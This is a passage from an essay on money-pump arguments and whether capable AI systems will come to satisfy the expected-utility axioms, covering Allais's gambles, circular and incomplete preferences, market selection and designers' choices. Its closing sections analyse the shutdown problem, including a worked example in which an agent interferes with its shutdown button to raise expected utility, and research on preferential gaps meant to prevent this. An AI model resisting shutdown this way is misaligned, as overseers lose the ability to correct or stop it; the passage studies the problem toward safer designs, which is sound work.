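A system could understand Savage's table and still prefer Gambles 1 and 4. On the loss route that doesn't matter, because the system will change its preferences anyway if they lead to losses. The usual way to show that they do is with a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together leave it worse off whatever happens. According to the exploitability premise, a money pump exists for every violation of the four axioms. Whether that is true depends on the axiom and, to a surprising extent, on how the agent plans.

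### A money pump on Allais's gambles

In *The Allais Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes an agent that pays a penny to move a switch and another penny to move it back. He later described the same switch on Arbital. In both versions, one pair of gambles is just a chance of playing the other pair.

Savage's version of the gambles takes a little more work, because tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 in one pair and nothing in the other. Suppose the agent holds Gamble 3 but prefers Gamble 4, so it pays a trader a penny to swap. The trader then reveals whether the agent's ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, Gamble 4 now gives ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, while Gamble 3 would pay $500,000 for certain. If the agent, like Savage, would now rather have the certain money, it pays a second penny to swap back.

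| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Making the trades | $499,999.98 | $499,999.98 | Minus 1 cent |

The agent is worse off on every ticket.

Another agent might prefer the ten chances in eleven once it knows that its ticket is among the first eleven. It would then keep Gamble 4, having paid a penny for something it wanted. But a trader can exploit this agent in the same way with Gambles 1 and 2. The agent holds Gamble 2 and pays a penny for Gamble 1. If its ticket is among the first eleven, it pays another penny to give up the certain $500,000 and go back to the ten chances in eleven. Compared with keeping Gamble 2, it has lost two cents on tickets 1 to 11 and one cent on the rest. An agent that is indifferent at this stage won't pay to swap back, but the trader can offer it a tenth of a cent to swap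 and still make a profit. One of these pumps works on any agent that makes Allais's choices, as long as it either prefers one of the two options or is indifferent between them once it knows its ticket is among the first eleven.

The pump also relies on the agent treating each offer as if it were the last and ignoring any plan it made earlier. Decision theorists call such an agent myopic.

Myopic agents, which consider only one offer at a time, can lose money even if they obey every axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses a case in which a trader offers an endless series of trades, each of which adds to the agent's money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it never stops, it must hand everything back and pay a fee. A myopic agent that likes money will accept every offer and so end up with a loss. When a myopic agent loses money, then, the cause may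 be its shortsightedness rather than its preferences.

### An agent that foresees the next offer

One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that he wouldn't pay the first penny because he knew he would later pay to move the switch back. An agent holding Gamble 3 can reason in the same way. If it buys Gamble 4 and its ticket is among the first eleven, it will buy Gamble 3 back, so the trades would only reduce its balance. It refuses the first offer and loses nothing. Working from the last choice back to the first is called backward induction.

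A trader can get around it by charging at the start. Suppose the agent holds Gamble 4 but would prefer a certain $500,000 if its ticket were among the first eleven. The trader announces that, if the ticket is among them, the agent can exchange its ten chances in eleven for the certain money for free. The agent knows it would accept, so keeping Gamble 4 now amounts to having Gamble 3, which it likes less. When the trader offers to cancel the exchange for a penny, the agent pays. It now has Gamble 4 minus a penny, but it could have kept Gamble 4 for nothing by refusing both offers.

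Gustafsson also has a pump that uses only the two preferences Allais asked about, so it doesn't matter what the agent thinks about the eleven tickets. In Savage's dollars, it works like this. A coin toss will give the agent Gamble 3 on heads and Gamble 2 on tails. After the toss, the trader will offer to replace Gamble 3 with Gamble 4, or Gamble 2 with Gamble 1, for two cents. The agent knows that it will accept either way. But before the toss, its chances are these:

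| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the trades (Gamble 3 or 2) | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Accepting the trades (Gamble 4 or 1) | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The trades would leave the agent with the odds it already has and two cents less, so it pays one cent before the toss to cancel them. It pays even though it understands the whole arrangement and could have had the same odds for free.

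Both pumps assume that at each point the agent considers only what it can still get, not how it arrived there. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent cannot violate independence if it decides in this way and its later choices also agree with its earlier plans. Anyone who makes Allais's choices must therefore give up one of these two conditions. The agents in the last two examples departed from their earlier plans and took a loss as a result.

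### An agent that keeps to its plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed giving up the other condition. In 1990 he described a resolute chooser, which picks the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out, even when it would otherwise have chosen differently. If it holds Gamble 3, it can plan to buy Gamble 4 and keep it. If it then learns that its ticket is among the first eleven, it still turns down the certain $500,000. It has spent one penny and has the gamble it wanted. In the coin-toss case, it plans to refuse every offer and does so.

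*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) points out that a resolute agent, one that keeps to its plans, can depart from expected utility without ever choosing a strategy that does worse than another whatever happens. The paper regards psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice. That doubt is reasonable for people, who often abandon their plans when the time comes to act, but it carries less weight for a machine, because its builders may be able to make it keep to a plan.

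In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defended a view that requires less willpower. He argued that a risk still matters after it has passed, because the agent has borne it. An agent with Gamble 4 accepted an 89% chance of holding one of tickets 12 to 100 and getting nothing. After learning that it has escaped this, the agent can still treat the remaining choice as part of the larger gamble, and so prefer to try for the $2,500,000. Allais had complained that Savage crossed out tickets that were part of what one was choosing. Machina in effect applied the same complaint after the draw.

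Gustafsson examines six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In his view, an agent that follows its plan against its present preference acts irrationally, because that preference already takes account of everything it cares about. If the agent instead changes its preferences so that it wants to follow the plan, this suggests that something was wrong with the old ones. An agent could also make itself unable to deviate, but that is an extra option, which a trader could make expensive to use. Gustafsson also considers it irrational for an agent to care about keeping to its plans, or about not being pumped, for its own sake, because whatever the agent gave up earlier is a sunk cost.

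These objections have some force if the question is what rationality requires. But the loss route depends on what the agent would lose, and an agent that sticks to its plans keeps its money even if doing so is irrational. Gustafsson says that his argument against circular preferences doesn't aim to show that avoiding them is useful. Of his objections, only the one about the price of commitment points to a loss, and it applies only to agents that have to pay to commit themselves. An agent doesn't have to pay if its builders or its training made it resolute. It will keep choosing Gambles 1 and 4 whenever it faces them at the outset, and it won't lose money to either of the Allais pumps.

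Some readers of Yudkowsky's post defended the choices on other grounds, saying that certainty is worth something in itself, or that ending up with nothing is worse after turning down certain money. One of them would happily have paid both pennies and compared them to the cost of insurance. If an agent cares about such things, then "nothing, after refusing a sure prize" is a different outcome from "nothing", and Allais's choices may not violate the axioms. Gustafsson allows two outcomes to count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. But a forecaster needs to know whether the system actually cares about the difference, regardless of whether it is rational to do so.

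### Circular preferences

The case for a sure loss is strongest when preferences run in a circle. In Gustafsson's example, a dean has three contracts for a new professor: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers assistant to full because it pays a lot more. But she also prefers associate to assistant, and full to associate, because each step up brings prestige for only slightly less money. Starting with the full professorship, she pays $20 for each of three swaps and, like Yudkowsky's taxi passenger, ends up where she began, $60 poorer.

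If she foresaw all three offers, she would stop after the first swap and keep the assistant professorship. But suppose the dean instead starts by offering to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship, and if she refuses that too, the assistant professorship. Working backward, she sees that she would accept the last offer and give up her full professorship to become an assistant professor. She prefers being an associate professor to that, so she would accept the second offer. But she would rather pay $20 and stay a full professor than become an associate professor. So she pays, although she could have kept her full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

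This pump assumes very little about her other preferences. She can't escape it by choosing her favorite plan and sticking to it, because whichever contract she ends up with, she prefers another. She could still adopt a rule never to pay for what she already has. That would save her money, but her preferences would still be circular, so she would need some other basis for choosing a contract.

An agent can avoid such circles and still violate transitivity. Someone who cares only about taste might be indifferent between one lump of sugar in their coffee and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. To extend the pump to this person, Gustafsson needs a further assumption, such as that when they are indifferent between two options, a tiny charge on one makes them prefer the other. This still doesn't cover an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C,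 but has no view on how A compares with C. To rule this out, he needs completeness.

The same difficulty arose in the comments on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter produced a small theorem about an agent that has a price for switching between any two possible worlds. If nobody can take money from the agent through a cycle of switches, its preferences have no cycles. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but said it didn't establish the transitivity von Neumann and Morgenstern need, let alone expected utility. The commenter accepted this, and had already pointed out that giving the agent a price for every switch assumes completeness.

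### Gaps in preference

An agent that violates completeness has no preference between some options but isn't indifferent between them either. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant indifference, all three pizzas would have the same utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni over mushroom, so no utility function fits these preferences.

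Thornley calls this lack of a ranking a preferential gap, and a small bonus may not close it. A person who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them if the egg comes with an extra dollar. This seems to make a pump possible. The person starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, which they don't consider worse. They then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, which they don't consider worse than the album either, and end up a dollar poorer than they started.

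But they don't have to make both swaps. Thornley argues that they can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg, they will refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. This is his answer to the objection that a trader can move such a person in whichever direction is profitable, because someone with no preference has no reason to object.

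He also shows that this policy never requires acting against a preference, as long as the agent foresees the offers and its strict preferences are transitive. The agent would not have given up the egg if every later option were worse than the egg, so at least one is not worse. The agent can't prefer a forbidden option to that one, because forbidden options are worse than the egg, and that option would then be worse than the egg too.

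Gustafsson nevertheless argues that rationality requires completeness. He thinks the egg should no longer influence the choice at the second swap, because it is already gone. Either option is then permissible, so the mistake must be the first swap, which risked a loss without the prospect of anything the person prefers to the egg. A rational agent would take precautions against such losses. But precautions can lead to a sure loss, as the following four offers show.

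1. Pay $1 to end the dealings and keep the egg.
2. If the agent refuses, pay $2 to end them and keep the egg.
3. If it refuses again, swap the egg for the album.
4. If it refuses a third time, swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album minus $1 instead of the album, with no chance of anything it prefers to the album. So it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it is then choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks ending up with the egg minus $2, with no chance of anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So the cautious agent pays $1 immediately, although it could have refused all four offers and kept the egg.

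Thornley's policy blocks the last step of this reasoning. An agent that has refused the album won't take the album minus a dollar, so it can safely refuse the third offer, and the others as well. Gustafsson grants that a requirement to follow one's plan unless one prefers not to would defeat his argument for completeness, but he doesn't see what would be irrational about departing from a plan without such a preference. He may be right, but to block the loss route it is enough that an agent can follow the policy and save money by doing so. If losses are what drive the agent to change, adopting the policy ends the losses and leaves the gap in its preferences.

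In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gives a more general rule of this kind. Thornley has proposed building AI systems with preferential gaps so that they will let people shut them down, and Wentworth and Lorell had argued that gaps would make such systems choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. Under Petersen's rule, the agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless that plan was worse at an earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable. He proves that an agent that plans ahead and follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, provided its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

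Wentworth objected in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen had compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. Petersen added in his reply to Wentworth that an agent that picks one of two unranked options today might well pick the other if it faced the same choice again. That seems right as far as prediction is concerned, because an observer who took the first choice as a sign of a fixed preference could easily get the next one wrong.

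Petersen shows that when the agent meets options it had never considered, the rule may close some of the gaps over time, but never all of them.

Thornley concludes that if the argument for completeness fails, so do the arguments for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's versions of them rely on completeness. This is true of independence in the strong form that the representation theorem needs, but not of Allais's choices. The coin-toss pump uses two strict preferences and does not assume completeness, so an agent whose other preferences are incomplete can still lose money by choosing Gambles 1 and 4.

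Giving up completeness weakens the case for independence in another way. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if there are gaps among a rich enough set of outcomes, independence conflicts with another plausible condition. Under this condition, an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proposes keeping the gaps and this condition, and rejecting independence.

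### Refusing any risk of the worst outcome

Nobody has found a money pump that exploits violations of continuity. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. This person prefers two bars to one by some margin, so they would also prefer two bars minus a penny to one bar. Since they prefer one bar to any gamble between two bars and death, they prefer two bars minus a penny to two bars with any risk of death.

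They will therefore pay a penny to remove a 1% risk of dying, a one-in-a-million risk, or any smaller risk. This is not a sure loss, because each penny removes a real chance of dying. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". It requires a further principle, that one shouldn't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, and he admits that this principle may be less plausible than the one against paying for nothing.

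Exploitability is therefore false as a claim about all four axioms, or at least nobody has given good grounds for it. Someone could repair the argument by adding that capable AI systems will also refuse to pay fixed prices for tiny changes in risk, but this needs a separate defense, because a system that regarded some outcome as infinitely bad might reasonably pay them. Another option is to drop continuity. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to describe agents that satisfy only the other three axioms. Such agents may need several utility functions, ranked by priority, where a lower one matters only if the options tie on all those above it. A forecaster could also assume continuity to keep the model simple, but then avoiding losses would no longer be the reason to expect continuity.

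### What an agent must do to avoid losses

The table shows which violations expose an agent to a loss, depending on how the agent plans. It doesn't cover how likely anyone is to offer the trades that would cause the loss.

| How the agent plans | Circular preferences | Allais's choices | Preferential gaps | No risk of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer by itself | Sure loss | Sure loss, if it has a view about the eleven tickets | Possible loss | No sure loss |
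| Looks ahead, but ignores its past choices | Sure loss | Sure loss | Possible loss, or a sure loss if it takes precautions | No sure loss |
| Looks ahead and keeps to its plan | Avoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable | No sure loss |

An agent that looks ahead but can't commit itself to a plan has good reason to give up circular preferences and the choices in the Allais paradox. It still doesn't have to satisfy continuity, so it may not maximize expected utility. If it can remember which options it has turned down, it can also keep its preferential gaps.

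An agent that can keep to a plan is under much less pressure. This is a problem for the forecast, because we would expect capable systems to be able to make a plan and stick to it. Suppose such a system prefers Gambles 1 and 4 and discovers that this could cost it money. It could change one of its preferences to satisfy independence, or it could keep both and stop reconsidering its plans halfway through. Both would prevent the loss, but only the first would make it an expected utility maximizer. A system that was cautious about changing what it wants, as Omohundro expected self-improving systems to be, would have a reason to choose the second.

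## Would losses, competition or designers remove violations?

An agent that prefers Gambles 1 and 4 can protect its money by keeping to its plans. Suppose an agent can't do this, so its violation exposes it to a sure loss. According to the avoidance premise, a capable AI system won't be in that position, because something will have removed the violation. If violations make a system less competent, the pressures that make AI systems more competent should tend to remove them. But nobody has a reason to remove a violation that would be more trouble to repair than to keep.

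### Possible losses and actual losses

A violation causes no loss until the agent meets trades that exploit it. To exploit the professor's circular preferences among three contracts, the dean had to know those preferences, want her money and have the contracts to offer. If the professor stood to lose $60 and had a one-in-a-million chance of ever meeting such a dean, her expected loss was six thousandths of a cent. Some losses need no trader, as when a person with circular preferences among cities keeps moving, but they come only from violations that ordinary life happens to trigger.

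Coherent preferences also do little to protect an agent from exploitation. Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, swindlers can give it false information, governments can threaten it with force, and investors who understand the market better can profit from it. Developers who want a system to keep its money might therefore do better to teach it finance than to check its preferences for cycles.

A principle from Omohundro's 2007 talk supports this, although he didn't apply it to coherence. A body has limited room for its heart and lungs, so a slightly bigger heart is worth having only if it does more good than the lung tissue it displaces. In the best design, no such exchange would help. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to balance all their parts in this way, down to their memories and blocks of code. A system that divided its effort by the same rule would look for violations only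 until some other use of its time became more valuable.

Omohundro's main reply to the point about rare losses is that a self-improving system looks ahead and can repair a violation before anyone exploits it, but looking ahead doesn't make a rare loss any larger. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky relies more on how little computation the repair takes. He expects optimization to remove a wasteful behavior if it can do so "at a reasonable computational cost", and an agent needs almost no computation to stop taking taxis in a circle. Even the professor should repair her preferences if she could do it for less than six thousandths of a cent.

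AI systems could also lose more than professors from the same violations. Millions of copies of a system may share the same preferences, and an adversary who obtains its code can test it in private for trades it would accept. A loss that is negligible for one person could therefore be well worth preventing in an AI system.

Some violations would take a lot of computation to remove, even if a system tried to. Suppose an agent describes the world using 300 yes-or-no facts, which is a crude description. There are then 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could go through them one by one to work out an expected utility. Iris van Rooij and other cognitive scientists argued in 2018 that an agent can't avoid this problem by choosing as if it had done the calculation, because if its choices always matched the right answers,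 it would have solved the problem.

An agent can make the calculation manageable by describing the world more coarsely, though it will then ignore differences that may matter. It can also approximate. Philosophers have extended the sure-loss argument to such agents, showing that they can gain by coming closer to coherence even if they don't reach it. This helps a forecaster who only wants to use expected utility as a rough model.

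Companies offer some evidence about which violations fierce competition removes. Many boards decide by majority vote, and a majority can have circular preferences even if no member does, as can happen when three directors rank three possible sites for a factory.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. In practice, a board with these members would compare two sites, compare the winner with the third, and then stop, rather than keep moving the factory. If it started with X and Y, it would build at Z, and if it started with Y and Z, it would build at X. So the cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda, but it doesn't make the company keep losing money.

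Competition has evidently not forced companies to give up majority voting. This is fairly weak evidence about AI systems, because directors may seldom disagree in exactly this pattern, and voting may have advantages that outweigh an occasional inconsistent decision. Still, it shows that an organization can be exploitable in principle and do well for a long time.

### What incoherence has cost people

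Psychologists have put much more effort into finding violations than into finding out what losses they cause. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched for evidence of such losses. They found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, and none showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular choices among three or more options.

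They also looked at preference reversals, which are closely related to circular preferences. Suppose a person would rather have lottery ticket A, which will probably win, than ticket B, which offers a larger prize. The same person says they would sell A for no less than $3 and B for no less than $5. A trader can sell them B for $5, let them swap it for A, and buy A back for $3. The person then has no ticket and $2 less than they started with.

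Of 1,036 articles on reversals and the rule they break, only four tested whether anyone lost money this way. In all four, trading reduced either the reversals or their cost. In one experiment, reversals started at a third of choices, fell by half after three rounds and were under 5% after nine. In another, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 people after three rounds. Losses therefore reduce people's reversals quite well when they are real and repeated. However, people can evidently also learn to lose less without becoming more consistent. In one of the four experiments, trading cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% without making reversals any less common.

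We can learn little about Allais's choices from any of this. Arkes and colleagues looked for losses from violating "independence", but they meant the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and they found no actual loss in any of 200 publications. They also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents named ten studies. Only one seemed worth a closer look, and its bets were hypothetical.

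Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for losses does not show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the losses too obvious to test, or tested for them, found nothing and failed to get the result published. People may also avoid losses because they notice when someone is exploiting them, as we would expect if losses lead people to remove violations.

Another possible explanation is that people's losses come from being wrong and have little to do with incoherence. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, has coherent beliefs. In South Africa, a government that held a similar belief delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS but also gives a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, but would still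 have made the right decision.

In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (2016), Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer and found no evidence that those with inconsistent beliefs were less accurate or worse off. This is only one survey on one topic, but if accuracy and coherence are often so loosely connected, a training process that rewards good results could greatly improve a system's beliefs while leaving many of its violations in place.

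### What an incoherent agent would build

A capable system might understand its violation, be able to repair it easily, and still have a reason not to. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to change at least one of these three. If it makes the successor prefer A to C, then whenever the successor has C, it will be willing to pay to swap it for A, which is a worse outcome by the designer's own preferences.

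So if the designer cares about what happens no matter which system brings it about, it has a reason to give its successor its own circular preferences. It also has a reason not to, because a successor with those preferences may pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Which reason is stronger depends on how often each situation comes up, and the designer could weaken the second by adding a rule against paying for anything the successor has already given up. A designer that prefers Gambles 1 and 4 has the same problem, because a coherent successor can't share both preferences.

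In *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous contributor DragonGod doubted that intelligent systems will come to maximize a single fixed utility function. One commenter expected agents to remove explicit inconsistencies among the things they care about, but not to turn themselves into utility maximizers in general, because that would conflict with their existing preferences. Another pointed out that such agents could build separate systems that maximize expected utility without changing themselves.

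DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to build a sophisticated system to such a specification, because developers get these systems only by searching for them, as in training. The commenter answered that one can always put a capable mind inside a loop that scores plans and picks the best, though this would be inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea. The commenter is probably right that this is possible, but that doesn't give the agent a motive.

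The avoidance premise is therefore too strong, but the more cautious forecast that systems will tend toward coherence could still be right. The tendency should be strongest where violations cause large and frequent losses. For example, a system that trades with people all day might be nearly coherent in those trades but quite incoherent about gambles it never faces.

### A coherent way to go broke

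Competition might remove violations even if no agent repaired its own, because coherent agents could gradually take the resources of incoherent ones. This assumes that coherent agents do better, but a simple betting game shows that they don't always do so.

Take a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. In each round, a gambler can stake any fraction f of his money on heads at even odds. His money is multiplied by 1 + f if he wins and by 1 − f if he loses, so on average it is multiplied by

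0.6 × (1 + f) + 0.4 × (1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f

This is largest when f is 1, so a gambler who maximizes expected money stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds, he has a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times his original money and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. On average, he multiplies his money by 6.2.

A gambler who wants to last should look at the logarithm of his money instead. Gains and losses multiply from round to round, so their logarithms add up, and over many rounds the total depends on the average

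g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The slope of this function is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero when f is 0.2. At that stake g is about 0.020, so his money typically grows by about 2% a round. The engineer John Kelly worked out this rule at Bell Labs in the 1950s.

| Stake in each round | Growth of average money per round | Typical long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
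| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each to play this game for half an hour. Most were students of economics and finance or young finance professionals. The payout was capped at $250, and about 95% of players would have reached the cap by betting a constant 10% to 20% of their money on heads each time. Only 21% reached it, while 28% lost everything, and 18 of the 61 bet all their money on a single flip at least once.

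Players also bet on tails surprisingly often, and 29 of them did so more than five times. This costs real money, and anyone who would rather have a 40% chance of a prize than a 60% chance of the same prize violates the axioms. But the players may instead have had mistaken beliefs, since those who bet on tails most often tended to do it after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Either way, Haghani and Dewey found no sign that people's betting improved during the half-hour game, whereas the people who had reversed their preferences learned from a few rounds with a trader.

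The gambler who stakes everything satisfies all four axioms. His utility equals his money, and he maximizes its expected value. If competition removes people who go broke, it will remove him along with the incoherent players.

### Which traders survive

The gambler who stakes 20% also maximizes expected utility, with the logarithm of wealth as his utility. A defender of the forecast can therefore say that competition favors expected utility maximizers, provided they have the right utility function. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved such a result for asset markets in 1992. As Sandroni (2000) summarizes it in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, if all traders follow the same savings rule, those who maximize the expected logarithm of next period's outcomes end up with all the wealth. In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*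 (2003), Sinn proves something similar for biological selection. Relative to a population that maximizes expected log utility, a population with any other preference about risk will almost certainly disappear.

This is a good reply, but it proves less than the forecaster needs. The winning rule only covers how to stake wealth, so a trader could follow it and still choose Gambles 1 and 4 whenever the choice had no effect on survival. The rule also violates continuity, one of the four axioms, if ruin is a possible outcome. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so someone who strictly maximized the expected logarithm of wealth would refuse any chance of complete ruin, however small.

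The second half of the theorem is less favorable to the forecast. In a survey of this research, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley note that many rules a rational trader might follow don't give the fastest growth. Traders who use them can lose everything to traders whose rules no expected utility maximizer would follow. And selection can favor only rules that somebody is using. The economist Armen Alchian made this point in 1950 by comparing competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

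Later theorems answer a different question, though they appear to give the forecaster more support. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes a market where traders with log utility can bet on each period's events. Suppose two such traders start with equal wealth, and event A has a 60% chance in each period. The first trader knows this, and the second believes the chance is 50%. Each divides their bets in proportion to their beliefs. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, when A happens and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, when it doesn't. These are the same multipliers as in the coin game with a 20% stake, so the ratio typically grows by about 2% a period, and after 300 periods the first trader has about 420 times as much as the second.

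The second trader satisfies every axiom and loses because of a false belief. Sandroni, like Blume and Easley (2006) in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studies the same kind of contest under more general conditions. Everyone in their models maximizes expected utility, but traders can have different beliefs. If traders can bet on every possible event and are equally patient, and the economy's total wealth has a limit, those with accurate beliefs win. Log utility no longer gives an advantage, because traders with other attitudes to risk can adjust how much they save. These theorems can't show that markets eliminate people who violate the axioms, because everyone in the models satisfies them.

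Whether accurate traders win also depends on the conditions. A patient trader saves more, which can make up for bad predictions. In the example above, the trader with the false belief would win if she valued next period's consumption at 97% of this period's and her rival valued it at only 95%. When traders can't bet on everything, accurate traders can also lose out by behaving sensibly. If overly optimistic traders push up the price of an asset, the accurate ones may decide saving isn't worthwhile, spend more now, and gradually disappear from the market. In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) finds that with infinitely many traders, the market can favor lucky traders with wrong beliefs over skilled traders with accurate ones.

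*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a study by Scott Condie that tests whether a market eliminates people who violate an axiom. The traders he studied dislike unknown odds, as did most of the people Ellsberg asked about his urns. Such a trader considers a set of probabilities and judges each portfolio by the worst of them. Condie put these traders in a market with expected utility maximizers whose beliefs were correct. If the economy as a whole faced no risk, the cautious traders could survive by holding safe portfolios. If it did face risk, and the true probabilities lay well inside the range they considered, they did not survive. Either they held no risky assets and missed the reward for taking risks, or they held some and traded like pessimists with false beliefs.

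This is the best evidence that competition can remove violations of the axioms. But it covers only one kind of violation, and the market removes it only if the economy is risky and somebody in it already has correct beliefs. Nobody seems to have shown the same for Allais's choices or for gaps in preference.

In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that if natural selection was his colleagues' reason for believing that firms maximize profits, "then we should postulate that basis itself". Blume and Easley came to agree with him after finding that a market can drive out efficient firms. Likewise, a forecaster who expects competition to produce coherent AI systems should say what the systems will compete for, who their rivals will be and how the losers will be removed. Depending on the answers, competition may favor accuracy or patience much more than independence.

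### Builders who want the axioms, and builders who don't

On the design route, a system becomes coherent because its builders want it to be from the start, so nothing has to go wrong first. Many builders have said they want this. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, presents maximizing expected utility as the general rule for a rational agent. In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman described the aim of AI research as constructing a synthetic Homo economicus, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks.

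Builders who write the decision procedure themselves can come close to meeting this specification. Omohundro imagined a chess program whose utility is the total number of games it wins. A programmer could give it that utility function and have it choose the moves with the highest expected utility. The program would then be coherent by construction, as far as its computing power allowed.

Training gives builders less control. They can adjust a system according to its average reward, which is an expected utility. But the expected utility formula then describes how they score the system, and the trained system may have any preferences that scored well. Builders could also train for the axioms directly, as they could for any other target. To the extent that training searches for whatever performs well, the design route becomes a version of the loss route, and violations will disappear as far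 as they lower the score.

Some designers don't want their systems to satisfy the axioms. Thornley, for example, proposes building systems with preferential gaps so that they will let people shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem behind the proposal. It concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about what results from its actions, not about whether it interfered with the button. He proves that if such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed.

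Suppose the agent gives utility 10 to carrying on and 4 to being shut down. If it does nothing, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, so doing nothing has an expected utility of 7. Interfering reduces the chance to 10% and has an expected utility of 9.4. The builder might try to fix this by setting both utilities to 10, which makes the agent indifferent. But if a slightly better task then raises the utility of carrying on to 10.1, interfering has an expected utility of 10.09 and doing nothing only 10.05, so the agent will interfere again.

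A gap in preference is more robust, because a small bonus may not close it. An agent with no preference between a short life and a long one might still have none when the long life becomes a little better, and then the theorem doesn't imply that it will touch the button. Thornley doesn't assume completeness, so his agent can have this gap without violating his assumptions.

In experiments published in 2024, Thornley and several co-authors trained agents along these lines. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The reward for a given number of coins shrank each time an agent repeated an episode length. The agents learned to choose among the lengths more or less at random, while still collecting coins effectively within each length. The agents were very simple, and random choice is only indirect evidence of a gap. But optimization pressure produced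 this behavior because the builders had designed the reward to encourage it.

Yudkowsky had suggested on Arbital that it might be possible, though difficult, to build an incoherent agent if safety required it. The builders would have to resist pressures toward coherence from their own training process and any that the agent applied to itself. Thornley's policy for avoiding sure losses would relieve one of these pressures.

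Designers can also try to build a system that accepts shutdown and still has complete preferences. Thorstad describes his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog wants to eat it, but evidently prefers to drop it once his owner has asked. An AI system like the dog could satisfy all four axioms if the outcomes it ranked included whether it had done what people asked. It would then care about more than the results of its actions, and Thornley's theorem wouldn't apply to it.

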